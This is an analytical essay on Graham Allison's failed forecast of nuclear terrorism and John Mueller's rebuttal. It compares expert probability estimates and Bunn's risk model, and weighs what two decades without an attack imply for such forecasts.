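# Graham Allison's failed forecast of nuclear terrorism, John Mueller's rebuttal, and what they imply for predictions of AI catastrophe

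## What Allison predicted in 2004, and why

Nuclear terrorism means a non-state group exploding a nuclear bomb, as opposed to a "dirty bomb", which only scatters radioactive material. None has ever happened. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism: The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged such an attack on the United States more likely than not within ten years. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, called the chance vanishingly small. The ten years passed without an attack, as did the next ten. The psychologist Steven Pinker later cited the record of failed nuclear predictions as a reason to doubt forecasts of catastrophe, including those about artificial intelligence. The lessons of the episode depend first on what Allison claimed, which was more complicated than a short summary suggests.

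As an assistant secretary of defense in 1993 and 1994, Allison worked with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan on shrinking the former Soviet nuclear arsenal. He first predicted when an attack would happen in *Must We Wait for the Nuclear Morning After?* (Allison, 1995), published in the Washington Post in April 1995, days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. He told readers to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets "before this decade is out", "in the absence of a determined program of action". He pointed to more than 30,000 Soviet weapons, and material for another 100,000, in a country whose controls were breaking down. He said a program to prevent an attack was possible but unlikely, so he expected an attack, but none had occurred when the decade ended.

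The idea reached a much larger audience after September 11, 2001. A month after the attacks, the director of the CIA told President Bush that an agent code-named Dragonfire had reported a small al-Qaeda nuclear bomb in New York City. Specialists searched the city for radiation and concluded that the report was probably wrong. Mueller recalls in a chapter published by the Cato Institute that in 2003 John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, saw "a high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a nuclear weapon or another weapon of mass destruction within two years. In the first presidential debate of 2004, the moderator asked for the most serious threat to national security, and both Bush and John Kerry named nuclear weapons in the hands of terrorists.

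### The case for an attack

Allison made his argument in a talk in New York that November. Joanne Myers hosted the talk, and the Carnegie Council published it as *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison and Myers, 2004). The first half of his book covers who could carry out an attack, what they would use, where they would get it, when they could have it and how they would bring it in.

Allison put al-Qaeda first among the groups that might carry out a nuclear attack. Its spokesman had announced the aim of killing four million Americans. Allison calculated that this would take about 1,400 attacks on the scale of September 11, so a group serious about that aim would need a different weapon. He estimated that a ten-kiloton bomb in Times Square on a workday could kill 500,000 people at once.

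Terrorists might steal a finished bomb or make one. To make one, they would need fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). About 100 pounds of the uranium would be enough. Allison thought Russia was the most likely source, since it had the most material and kept some of it where thieves might reach it. Pakistan also worried him. It had about fifty bombs, and assassins had twice come close to killing its president within a year. Allison doubted the bombs were better protected than the president. He also saw research reactors in countries such as Uzbekistan and Belarus as possible sources.

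Allison argued that a group with the uranium could finish a bomb in less than a year by using the Hiroshima design, which was so simple that its makers had not tested it before they dropped it. He thought getting the bomb into the United States would be even easier. A golf bag shipped from Jakarta to a club near New York had less than a 1% chance of being inspected, and terrorists could also hide the bomb in a bale of marijuana. Given all this, he asked why an attack had not happened already, and said that the country was "living on borrowed time".

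This is an argument that every step is possible. Allison's point about the Dragonfire report, for instance, was that nobody in the White House had grounds for dismissing it, which does not mean they had grounds for believing it. He did not estimate probabilities for the main steps or combine them into a total. Robert Gallucci, a former American diplomat, read the first half of the book in much this way in *Preventing the Unthinkable*, a review for The National Interest. He thought Allison wanted to show that an attack could really happen, and he wrote of that half's title, "Inevitable", that "he does not mean it".

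### How an attack could be both inevitable and preventable

In the second half of the book, titled "Preventable", Allison argued that governments could prevent nuclear terrorism by keeping fissile material away from terrorists. Terrorists cannot make it themselves, because that takes a state's money, large visible plants and about a decade of work. The existing stock is large but finite, and governments know how to lock things up, as the United States does with the gold in Fort Knox. He proposed three rules, called the Three No's. "No loose nukes" meant guarding every weapon and all fissile material as securely as that gold. The other two ruled out new national production of fissile material and new nuclear-armed states. He held that the risk would fall nearly to zero if governments followed all three.

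Critics objected that nothing can be both inevitable and preventable. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, admits that his first replies mostly repeated the book, and credits the investor Warren Buffett with a better one. If the chance of an attack is *p* each year and never changes, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10% a year, the chance of fifty quiet years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an attack is 99.5% likely. Cut the yearly chance to 1% and the same sum gives a 60.5% chance of no attack at all. (Researchers at Allison's own center at Harvard drew up the charts, in December 2003; that the argument is Buffett's rests on Allison's account.)

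The reply removes the contradiction, since "inevitable" describes what happens if the yearly risk stays where it is, and "preventable" means that governments can lower it. But it also makes "inevitable" a much weaker claim, because any steady risk becomes a near-certainty over a long enough period. At 1% a year, the level Allison presents as success, an attack within 500 years is over 99% likely. The argument therefore depends on the yearly figure, and the 10% is an illustration for which the arithmetic provides no evidence.

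Allison added his figure for the coming decade at the urging of several referees. He recalls that they told him before publication that people in Washington would want to know how likely an attack was on their watch. The figure is what he calls his best judgment, an expert's overall impression that is not based on a model.

### The forecast and its changing wording

Allison's forecast in *Nuclear Terrorism* was conditional. Mueller quotes his "considered judgment" that a terrorist nuclear strike "on America in the decade ahead is more likely than not", so long as the world stayed "on the current path". A Kirkus review reproduced on the publisher's page for the book quotes a similar sentence, which spells out the condition as the United States and other governments continuing to do what they were doing at the time.

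In the November 2004 talk, Allison put the odds of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years at 51 to 49, which leaves a 49% chance of no attack. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.49^(1/10), or about 6.9%. At that rate, an attack within fifty years is 97% likely, so Allison's own number, like Buffett's round one, makes an attack nearly "inevitable".

Allison's descriptions of the target varied. In the book, the target is America, and in the talk it is an American city. By April 2008, in the Washington Times article *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, he was describing the book's forecast as about "one of the great cities of the world". *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison, 2009) uses the same phrase. In 2018 he wrote that the published text had said "somewhere in the world". An attack somewhere in the world is at least as likely as an attack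 on America, so 51% for the whole world is a weaker forecast than 51% for one country.

Allison was already using the wider wording in the summer the book came out, though, so it would be unfair to treat it as a retreat made as the deadline approached. In his New York Times column *An American Hiroshima*, Nicholas Kristof (2004) reports that Allison had a standing offer to bet at 51 to 49 on a terrorist nuclear strike "somewhere in the world" within ten years. Kristof took the bet. Allison would pay him $5.10 if there was no attack by August 2014, and he would pay Allison $4.90 if there was. Kristof guessed that the risk over the decade was 20%, which made the bet worth about $3.10 to him on average. Allison made several such bets with more skeptical colleagues, staking $51 against $49 on an attack before December 31, 2014, and says he was happy to lose them.

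Accounts of the condition differ on how much new government action would release Allison from the forecast. In 2009 he described governments doing "no more and no less than they are doing today", and on that reading almost any new security program would release him. In 2018 he recalled the condition as the absence of "significant additional preventive actions". In Kristof's version, only "radical" new steps would count. Kristof's account of the betting terms omits the condition, so payment depended only on whether an attack came by the date. Someone who expected governments to change course should not have offered those terms, so the bets suggest that in 2004, as in 1995, Allison thought inaction was more likely.

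### Who else expected an attack

Allison's number was not an outlier among prominent people in the field, and some gave higher ones. Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb, told a congressional committee in 2007 that he put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at "maybe 20 percent per year". When a startled congressman asked him to repeat the figure, Garwin said he did not mean a dirty bomb, and allowed that the chance "could be 10 percent". A footnote in Allison's 2009 article dates the testimony to March 2009, but the main text gives March 2007, and Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, quoted the exchange in April 2007 in *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)*, on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Lewis, who worried about terrorist bombs himself, found Garwin's 20% "a bit much". It compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and he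 would have guessed a yearly risk about ten times lower, because fissile material is so hard to get. A model by Matthew Bunn, Allison's colleague at Harvard, gave about 3% a year.

William Perry, a former secretary of defense, thought Allison was too optimistic. According to Kristof's column, Perry gave even odds of a nuclear terrorist strike within six years.

The most widely cited figure comes from a survey by Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), he sent 132 questionnaires to security experts of his choosing and got 85 back. His fifth question asked how likely "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" was anywhere in the world within ten years. The average answer was 29.2% and the median 20%; four people who answered 100% helped raise the average. The question did not mention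 terrorists, so a strike by one state on another would count. In a separate question, 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack, but that doesn't show how much of the 29.2% they assigned to terrorism. Allison nonetheless compared the average with Bunn's ten-year estimate for nuclear terrorism, also 29%, and called the two identical.

From the same survey, Lugar also reported a combined risk of "as much as 70%" for an attack with any weapon of mass destruction over ten years. That figure covers biological, chemical and dirty-bomb attacks as well as nuclear ones, but a 2005 news headline misreported it as a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act" (listed in the appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Baxter, Booker and Scouras 2024). In the main report, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024)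 could not reproduce the 70% from the published answers. Treating the four risks as independent and compounding the median answers gives 67%, but Lugar said that the risks were not independent and could not be combined that way.

In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk* (2008). The commissioners judged that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. This forecast too covers much more than nuclear bombs. The commissioners considered a biological attack the biggest threat, according to The Washington Times (2008).

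Put on a yearly footing, with a constant risk assumed throughout, the forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast | What counts | Stated chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism, in America | 51% in 10 years | 6.9% |
| Kristof, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism, anywhere | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Perry, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism | 50% in 6 years | 10.9% |
| Lugar survey average, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, by terrorists or a state, anywhere | 29.2% in 10 years | 3.4% |
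| Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear terrorism, in American or European cities | 20% in a year, perhaps 10% | 10–20% |
| Graham-Talent commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of any weapon of mass destruction, anywhere | Over 50% in 5 years | Over 12.9% |

Allison cited most of these people to support his view, but their support is weaker than it looks. He was one of Lugar's 85 respondents and sat on the nine-member Graham-Talent commission, so two of the estimates partly reflect his own opinion. The survey also had a selection problem. Michael Krepon, another respondent, revisited its findings in 2009 in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible*, on Arms Control Wonk. He explained the respondents' gloom with an idea from the political scientist Richard Betts, that the people who take an interest in the question are the ones already inclined to worry about it.

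## Mueller's rebuttal and Allison's answer

Allison called John Mueller the most vocal of the skeptics about nuclear terrorism. Mueller came to the subject from terrorism in general. In *Overblown* (2006), he argued that politicians and a "terrorism industry" had inflated the threat, and he opened the book with a chapter on how little terrorists can destroy. A nuclear bomb is the obvious exception, and he addressed it in "The Atomic Terrorist", a paper he gave at the University of Chicago in January 2008, where he judged the likelihood of a terrorist group getting a bomb "vanishingly small". Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* contrasted that phrase with Allison's "inevitable" and questioned whether a group unable to shoot up a shopping mall after 2001 could manage something so much harder. Mueller (2010) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Atomic Obsession*.

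### Three routes to a bomb

A terrorist group could get a bomb from a government, steal one or build one. Mueller thought a government was very unlikely to hand one over. A government that did so would face retaliation if investigators traced the bomb, and could not control where the group used it. Al-Qaeda was an especially poor partner, since its declared enemies included every government in the Middle East, and it got on badly even with the Taliban who sheltered it. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, agreed that states were extremely unlikely to give terrorists a bomb deliberately, although President Bush had called hostile states the most likely source.

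In his Cato Institute chapter, Mueller argues that a stolen bomb would be hard to keep and harder to use, because the owner would soon notice the loss and start a worldwide hunt, and because very few people know how to set off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Russia and Pakistan both had violent enemies at home and so had strong reasons to guard their weapons. He expected Pakistan's guards to stay at their posts even if the government collapsed, because they would know that a stolen bomb would probably go off in their own country.

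The remaining route is building a bomb from stolen uranium, which Mueller, like most experts, considered the most likely. He divided it into twenty steps. Five cover the theft, in which the group has to find poorly guarded material and bribe insiders who will stay loyal, keep quiet and hand over real uranium. Two cover getting the material out of the country. Eight cover recruiting a skilled and loyal team, making the bomb, and keeping the work secret from police and neighbors for months or years. The last five cover transporting the bomb to the target country and detonating it. Mueller complained that most writers take such obstacles one at a time and show only that each is "not impossible", even though a group would have to get past all of them.

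Mueller expected readers to compare a nuclear plot to September 11, which also seemed far-fetched until it worked. But the hijackers needed loyalty but little skill, did not depend on criminals, and carried out the operation itself in a few hours. People building a bomb would need both loyalty and rare skills for months, and would have to trust smugglers and bribed officials.

### Multiplying twenty steps

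Mueller then made a chain-of-steps estimate, multiplying together the chances of success at each of 20 steps. If the chance is one in two at every step, which he thought absurdly generous to the terrorists, the overall chance is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. At one in three, which he called somewhat more realistic, it is (1/3)²⁰, or 1 in 3,486,784,401. The arithmetic for both figures in his book is correct.

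These odds are for a single effort, but Mueller also considered multiple efforts. A hundred would raise the first figure to about 1 in 10,000 and the second to about 1 in 35 million, though he could imagine only perhaps a dozen. Failed efforts would also show defenders which weaknesses to fix. He described the exercise as tentative, perhaps only illustrative. He wrote that the odds were nowhere near one in a thousand, though not "necessarily" one in 3.5 billion.

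The result depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to each step, and nobody has measured any of them. If each of the twenty steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole plot has about a 1 in 87 chance, and at 90% about 1 in 8. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Mueller says that one of his could as easily have been three. Splitting that step into three, each with a one-in-two chance, would lower the odds of success from one in a million to one in four million, even though the plot is the same.

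Multiplying the figures is also valid only if each one is the chance of passing a step *given that the group has passed all the earlier ones*. Mueller tried to make his steps independent but conceded that they might not be fully so in the statistical sense. He thought this could not matter much, because even if his one in 3.5 billion was too low by a factor of a thousand, the chance would still be only one in 3.5 million.

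The error can be much larger than that. Suppose half of all groups are capable, with a 90% chance at every step, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance at the first step is 50%, as in Mueller's calculation. But most of the weak groups fail there, so the remaining groups average an 82% chance at the second step, and those that pass it average 89% at the third. The chance of passing all twenty steps is about 6%, more than 60,000 times Mueller's figure. Real groups may be very different from these. Still, a group that has already stolen uranium and kept the theft secret is probably much more capable than average, and Mueller doesn't account for this when he uses 50% at every step.

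### Allison's objections

In 2009 Allison replied to the Chicago paper, which already contained the twenty steps and the one-in-a-million figure. He objected that some steps were unnecessary, such as placing a technically skilled team in the target country in advance, and that any group attempting a theft would already have completed others. He also objected to Mueller's assumption that the owners would notice the theft. Allison cited eighteen documented cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and said that in none of them had anyone reported the seized material missing.

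Even if half the steps on Mueller's list were unnecessary, the remaining ten, at one chance in two each, would leave only 1 chance in 1,024 of success. The point about early steps concerns when an attempt begins. A group that cannot recruit a physicist may never attempt a theft, so failures at that stage do make an attack less likely. We can account for them by lowering either the odds of success or the number of attempts, but not both. Mueller admits in a note that it is hard to say what counts as an attempt.

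Unnoticed thefts are a more serious problem for him. Several of his steps are hard because the whole world is looking for the uranium, with pursuers after the thieves, police on high alert, and a huge reward to tempt the smugglers. If nobody knows it is missing, all these steps become easier at once. But the evidence for unnoticed thefts is limited. Bunn, whom Allison quotes, said only that "nearly all" of the seized material had gone unmissed. The known thefts were also small. Mueller puts the total at under 16 pounds of highly enriched uranium, far short of one bomb, and says that none of the thieves had a buyer lined up. An owner might well overlook the loss of a few ounces but notice the loss of enough for a bomb.

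The two men also relied on different experts about how hard it is to build a bomb. Allison cited Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer, who thought it "very easy" for anyone who had the fissile material. Allison added that American weapons laboratories, after an inquiry from Senator Joe Biden, had built a crude device from off-the-shelf parts. Mueller cited Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, who found it "far-fetched at best" that an isolated terrorist group could do the same. The laboratories' success suggests that getting the parts is not the main obstacle, but it is weak evidence about what people who are not professional bomb designers could build.

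Allison compared smuggling a bomb to smuggling cocaine. By his figures, the authorities seize about 13% of the cocaine that passes through Mexico on its way to the United States. Mueller replied that drug smugglers can lose some shipments and still succeed, while a group with only one bomb cannot lose it. He also put the losses of cocaine from South America higher, at 35% to 70%, which means that 30% to 65% arrives. Three of Mueller's steps cover smuggling the bomb, and his assumption of a one in two chance of success at each gives the bomb a 12.5% chance of getting through. A heavy object that the police are looking for may well be harder to move than cocaine, but the assumption Mueller called generous still gives the bomb a lower chance of arriving than his own figures give cocaine.

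### Bunn's model

Allison preferred the model by his colleague Bunn, which counts attempts per year. Bunn assumed two groups with the will and some ability to get a bomb, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, or 0.6 attempts a year between them. He gave four ways to try:

- theft by outsiders, with 20% of attempts and a 20% chance of success
- theft through insiders, with 30% of attempts and a 30% chance
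- purchase on the black market, with 30% of attempts and a 20% chance
- a gift or sale by a state, with 20% of attempts and a 5% chance

Their weighted average is a 20% chance that an attempt yields a weapon or enough material for one. Bunn put the chance of turning this into a working bomb at 40%, and the chance of delivering and exploding it at 70%. Multiplying the three gives a 5.6% chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the risk over ten years is 29%.

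Bunn's insider route is close enough to Mueller's scenario to compare the two stage by stage.

| Stage | Mueller's steps | At one in two each | At one in three each | Bunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material through insiders | 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 243 | 30% |
| Moving it and making a bomb in secret | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 59,049 | 40% |
| Delivering and exploding the bomb | 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 243 | 70% |
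| Whole attempt | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 3,486,784,401 | 8.4% |

The gap comes almost entirely from the odds assigned to each stage. Repeated attempts explain little of it, since six attempts in a decade would raise Mueller's one in a million only to about six in a million. Mueller called Bunn's odds "wildly favorable to the terrorists". He calculated that they imply a success rate of nearly 90% at each step of manufacture and well over 90% at each step of delivery.

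Bunn called his values one plausible estimate, said that nobody can calculate the answer reliably, and invited readers to substitute their own numbers. Of these values, the number of attempts has the most evidence. He counted three to six known attempts in fifteen years, or a 10% to 20% chance per year for each of two groups. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With 10% to 20% instead, the ten-year risk falls to between 11% and 21%.

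Bunn had almost no historical record on which to base the success rates. He knew of no confirmed terrorist attack on a nuclear site that was clearly meant to steal material, and no confirmed insider theft that terrorists had arranged. None of the known black-market cases seemed to have come close to a sale to a real buyer. Halving both his assumed chance of getting the material and his assumed chance of making a bomb lowers the ten-year risk to 8%. Bunn himself attributed the match between his estimate and the average in Lugar's survey to chance. His model shows that fairly ordinary-looking assumptions can produce a substantial risk, but it gives no reason to prefer 29% to 8%.

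### Whether terrorists wanted a bomb

All these figures depend on at least one group trying to get a nuclear weapon. With one such group instead of two, Bunn's ten-year risk falls to 16%, and with none it is zero. He thought there was a reasonably strong case that no group had been trying until the late 1980s.

Allison's best example of a group that tried to get a nuclear bomb was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Until then most experts had agreed with Brian Jenkins, a leading student of terrorism, who wrote in 1975 that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". By 2006 Jenkins thought that many terrorists wanted both. The cult had $1 billion and a chemical weapons factory, but intelligence agencies had ignored it. Aum is good evidence that a rich group can plan mass murder unnoticed, but much weaker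 evidence that such a group can get a nuclear bomb, because Aum never got one despite its money.

Allison took al-Qaeda's leaders at their word. Osama bin Laden had called obtaining weapons of mass destruction "a religious duty". The 9/11 Commission concluded that his group had been trying to get nuclear weapons for at least ten years, and cited reports that he wanted a "Hiroshima". In August 2001 bin Laden had discussed such weapons with two Pakistani nuclear scientists.

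Mueller traced these claims to their sources and found little support for them. The only evidence the commission gave for the ten years was a story about an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993. It apparently came from a defector who had stolen $110,000 from al-Qaeda and was trying to sell what he knew, and the man who supposedly made the purchase said it never happened. The "Hiroshima" remark was third-hand. One of the Pakistani scientists had worked on producing fissile material, not on building bombs, and his son said his father had told bin Laden to forget the idea. A computer recovered in Afghanistan showed that al-Qaeda had set aside $2,000 to $4,000 for research on all weapons of mass destruction, while Aum had spent about $30 million on sarin alone. When bin Laden spoke of a "religious duty", he was talking about weapons to defend Muslims, and Mueller thought people had mistaken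 a claim to a right for a plan of attack.

Some of these points are weaker than others, because the alleged buyer had good reason to deny the story and figures from one computer are not a full set of accounts. David Albright, a physicist who studied the documents al-Qaeda left in Afghanistan, thought the group would probably have acquired nuclear weapons if it had stayed powerful there for several more years. But he found no evidence that it had a weapon or a team of nuclear scientists, and he judged its chances low after the American invasion in 2001. Al-Qaeda seems to have been interested in a bomb but to have made very little progress towards one, so it is hard to count its known efforts as the kind of attempt that, in Bunn's model, has a 1 in 18 chance of ending in a nuclear explosion.

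### Whether the odds matter

Allison thought policy did not depend on settling any of this. He wrote that risk is likelihood times consequences, and that the consequences of nuclear terrorism are so large that the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance is "relatively insignificant" in deciding how to respond. *All Stocks of Weapons-Usable Nuclear Materials Worldwide Must be Protected*, a paper from his own Belfer Center at Harvard, similarly argues that no one knows the real probability, but that the evidence and the stakes justify urgent action.

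Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 20% chance over a decade is an expected loss of $800 billion, and a 1% chance is an expected loss of $40 billion. Either sum would pay for many guards and locks, so Allison's argument holds for cheap measures, but the twentyfold difference matters a great deal for expensive ones. If each attempt has Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success and there are six attempts in a decade, the expected loss is only about $23 million, which would justify very little spending.

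Allison's argument from the stakes works if the chance of nuclear terrorism is around 1%, and Mueller agreed that a chance that high would be very serious. He denied only that the real chance was anywhere near 1%. He argued that at some point a risk becomes low enough to accept even if the result would be catastrophic. For example, drivers accept that a wheel might come off at speed, and Americans do not worry that British submarines could kill millions of them.

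Mueller also thought that alarm itself did harm. He argued that fear of the spread of weapons had made reactors harder to build and nuclear power more expensive. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, argued by contrast that keeping nuclear material away from terrorists was critical to the future of nuclear energy. Mueller's main example of harm was the Iraq war. The Bush administration had presented the 2003 invasion as a way to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear and other weapons and passing some to terrorists. Mueller put the war's deaths at well over 100,000, roughly the number often given for Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

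Allison agreed that the Iraq war was a terrible mistake, but wrote that "nuclear paranoia played no significant role" in it. He said Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program and that the intelligence agencies agreed. Bush had invaded Iraq while leaving alone North Korea, which had plutonium for two bombs, and Iran, which had a serious weapons program. Iraq also had no working link with al-Qaeda, so Allison concluded that Bush had chosen the war for other reasons.

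The evidence favors Mueller here. Paul Wolfowitz of the Defense Department called weapons of mass destruction the "core reason" for the war, and Bush's adviser Karl Rove later said that without the belief that Iraq had them, the administration would probably have looked for other ways to constrain Saddam. Kenneth Pollack, who argued for an invasion in a 2002 book, reported that Western agencies expected an Iraqi bomb between 2004 and 2008, which is hard to reconcile with the consensus Allison described. Bunn himself wrote that the fear of hostile states arming terrorists was "fundamental to the rationale" for the war. Allison could still be right about Bush's private motives, but the fear increased support for the war either way. The columnist Jacob Weisberg, for example, said he would not have backed it if he had known that Iraq had no active nuclear program.

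But Allison proposed locking up fissile material, and the war is a poor argument against that. Mueller supported the idea as sensible and fairly cheap, and also wanted a reliable inventory of the material and more research on tracing it. He was even willing to make stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a high priority, provided that governments gave slightly higher priority to avoiding wars inspired by worst-case fantasies.

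## What two decades without an attack show

Allison returned to his forecast in 2018, more than three years after its deadline passed without an attack. He wrote that he was "not ready to conclude" that he had been wrong, and asked readers to imagine a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Someone who gets tails on one toss learns very little about the coin, because tails comes up 49% of the time. Two tails in a row would not be strange either, since the chance is about one in four. He thought it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to show statistically that his estimate was wrong.

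Allison then made the forecast again. He wrote that his gut told him the odds of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 were "51 percent or higher". He called this the second flip of the coin, for the decade that began in 2015, but he was writing from the standpoint of late 2017, when three years of that decade had already passed without an attack. A 51% chance over the remaining seven years is about 9.7% a year, compared with 6.9% for the 2004 forecast. Taken literally, this raised his estimate, but elsewhere in the article he gives slightly better than even odds for "the next decade", which would leave it about the same.

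The second deadline also passed without an attack, and none has happened since. In November 2026, amid reports of an Iranian plot that the White House did not consider credible, *What to Know About the Threat of a ‘Dirty Bomb’* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) noted that even a dirty bomb would be unprecedented. *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond* (Walla, 2026) described two separate incidents involving radioactive material in Europe on a single day, but neither was a nuclear explosion. The warnings continue. *Nuclear terror threat ‘has never been so high’* (Lennon, 2026), a report for the United Nations news service, said drones and artificial intelligence had made the threat greater than ever.

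Allison still makes predictions about terrorism and nuclear weapons. Political Wire's *U.S. Faces ‘Serious Threat’ of Terror Attack* (2024) quotes an article in which he and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, warned of a terrorist attack "in the months ahead". Russia Matters' *Belfer Center’s Inaugural Carnesale Convenings Probe the Future of Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2026) describes his latest bet, made at a Harvard panel in April 2026, that the number of nuclear-armed states, now nine, would be different in ten years. Bunn was willing to bet that it would still be nine.

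### How much the record counts

The coin argument is about whether twenty years without an attack are so unlikely on Allison's estimate that we should reject it. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis if the results would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring had it been true. If the chance of an attack is 51% a decade, the chance of no attack is 24% over two decades (0.49²), 5.8% over four and 2.8% over five. Allison's estimate would therefore fail the test only after five decades without an attack, in the 2050s, so he is right that the record does not refute him.

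Two decades without an attack are still evidence against Allison's figure, though they don't refute it. We can measure the strength of that evidence by comparing his figure with a rival one. Suppose a skeptic in 2004 had put the chance of an attack at 1% a decade. The chance of two quiet decades would then have been 0.99², or 98%, about four times the 24% that follows from Allison's figure. Multiplying the odds someone gave the skeptic in 2004 by this likelihood ratio of about 4 to 1 gives the odds they should give the skeptic now. Someone who thought Allison and the skeptic were equally likely to be right should now be 80% confident in the skeptic. Someone who was 90% confident in Allison should still favor him, but at only 69%.

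The comparison with a coin also makes this evidence look weaker than it is. We know how mints make coins, so we have good reason to think a coin is nearly fair, and two tails hardly change our minds. Nobody had comparable knowledge about nuclear terrorism, so two decades without an attack should make us doubt Allison's 51% more than two tails would make us doubt that a coin is fair.

The same calculation works for the other estimates. The table holds each yearly risk constant for twenty years, which extends Garwin's figures beyond the one year they covered.

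| Estimate | Chance of an attack in ten years | Chance of twenty quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin, at 20% a year | 89% | 1.2% |
| Garwin, at 10% a year | 65% | 12% |
| Allison | 51% | 24% |
| Bunn | 29% | 50% |
| Kristof | 20% | 64% |
| Skeptic at 1% a decade | 1% | 98% |
| Skeptic at one in a million a decade | 0.0001% | 99.9998% |

Garwin's higher figure fails the 5% test. Bunn's 29% estimate easily passes it, because two decades without an attack are only about twice as likely under the skeptic's 1% estimate as under Bunn's.

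The last two rows are almost identical, so the record barely favors Mueller's very low numbers over a risk of 1% a decade. We would need about 1,400 years without an attack to favor one in a million over 1% by even 4 to 1. Anyone who believes the smaller number has to rely on arguments like Mueller's twenty steps.

Allison could have lowered his estimate without giving up his policy proposals. He admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy", and he thought his proposals made sense even if the odds of an attack were 15% per decade. At those odds, the chance of two decades without an attack is 72%.

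### Many forecasters, one outcome

Many prominent people expected an attack, but they were all predicting the same event, so we shouldn't count each of them as a separate failure. If twenty weather forecasters all give a 51% chance of rain tomorrow and it stays dry, they had a 49% chance of seeing that even if their forecast was right, and we have only one piece of evidence against them. If one forecaster gives a 51% chance of rain on each of twenty unrelated days and all twenty stay dry, the chance of that under the forecasts is less than one in a million, and we should stop trusting that forecaster.

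Allison, Perry, Garwin and Lugar's respondents predicted much the same event over overlapping years, often from the same reports about al-Qaeda and Russian stockpiles, so counting them all does not raise the 4 to 1 ratio. Allison's own forecasts cover separate periods, so each counts as a separate test. If we include his 1995 warning as a third forecast of 51%, although he gave no number at the time, correct forecasts would leave a 12% chance of no attack in all three periods.

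The shared error still casts doubt on what these experts believed about terrorists, as Allison acknowledged. After September 11, he wrote, anyone betting that no terrorist attack would kill more than 100 people in the United States over the next 16 years could have got odds of 1,000 to 1. No such attack occurred, and falling objects such as tree limbs killed far more Americans than terrorists did. He doubted that analysts, including himself, understood the fundamentals well.

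His explanation for the gap was close to Mueller's point about skilled and loyal teams. He argued that American wars had given more people a motive for attacks, weapons were easier to get, and crowded targets were everywhere, but that most terrorists lacked the ability to organize. The planner of September 11 was one of the few who had it. If terrorist groups rarely manage a large conventional attack, that is further evidence against a high estimate of the probability of a nuclear one.

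### Whether prevention worked

The calculations so far assume that the risk stayed constant. If Allison was right about the risk in 2004 but governments then cut it to a tenth of that level, the chance of two decades without an attack would have been 87%, nearly as high as on the skeptic's 1%. The absence of an attack therefore fits both a danger that governments reduced and one that was never large. In the first case, Allison's warning would be a self-defeating forecast, one that fails to come true because people acted on it.

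HSToday, a homeland security publication, calls this explanation more compelling than alarmism. In its 2024 report *Nuclear Terrorism*, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine wrote that it was "no accident" that the world had escaped a nuclear attack by states or terrorists.

Governments did a great deal to prevent an attack. According to Allison, the number of states holding fissile material fell from 52 in 1991 to 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. Much of the later progress came through four Nuclear Security Summits, which President Obama began in 2010. The summits brought together leaders from more than 50 countries, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) counts 935 commitments that came out of them. Since 2004 operators had also shut down more than fifty civilian research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, or converted them to fuel that is useless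 for bombs. American forces and their allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders.

Allison's own book helped bring about some of this. Obama read it as a young senator, and Harvard Kennedy School reports that it moved him to act. The school also credits Bunn with the idea for a program through which governments secured or removed more than four tons of fissile material. The warning clearly led to action, but it is much harder to show that the action prevented an attack.

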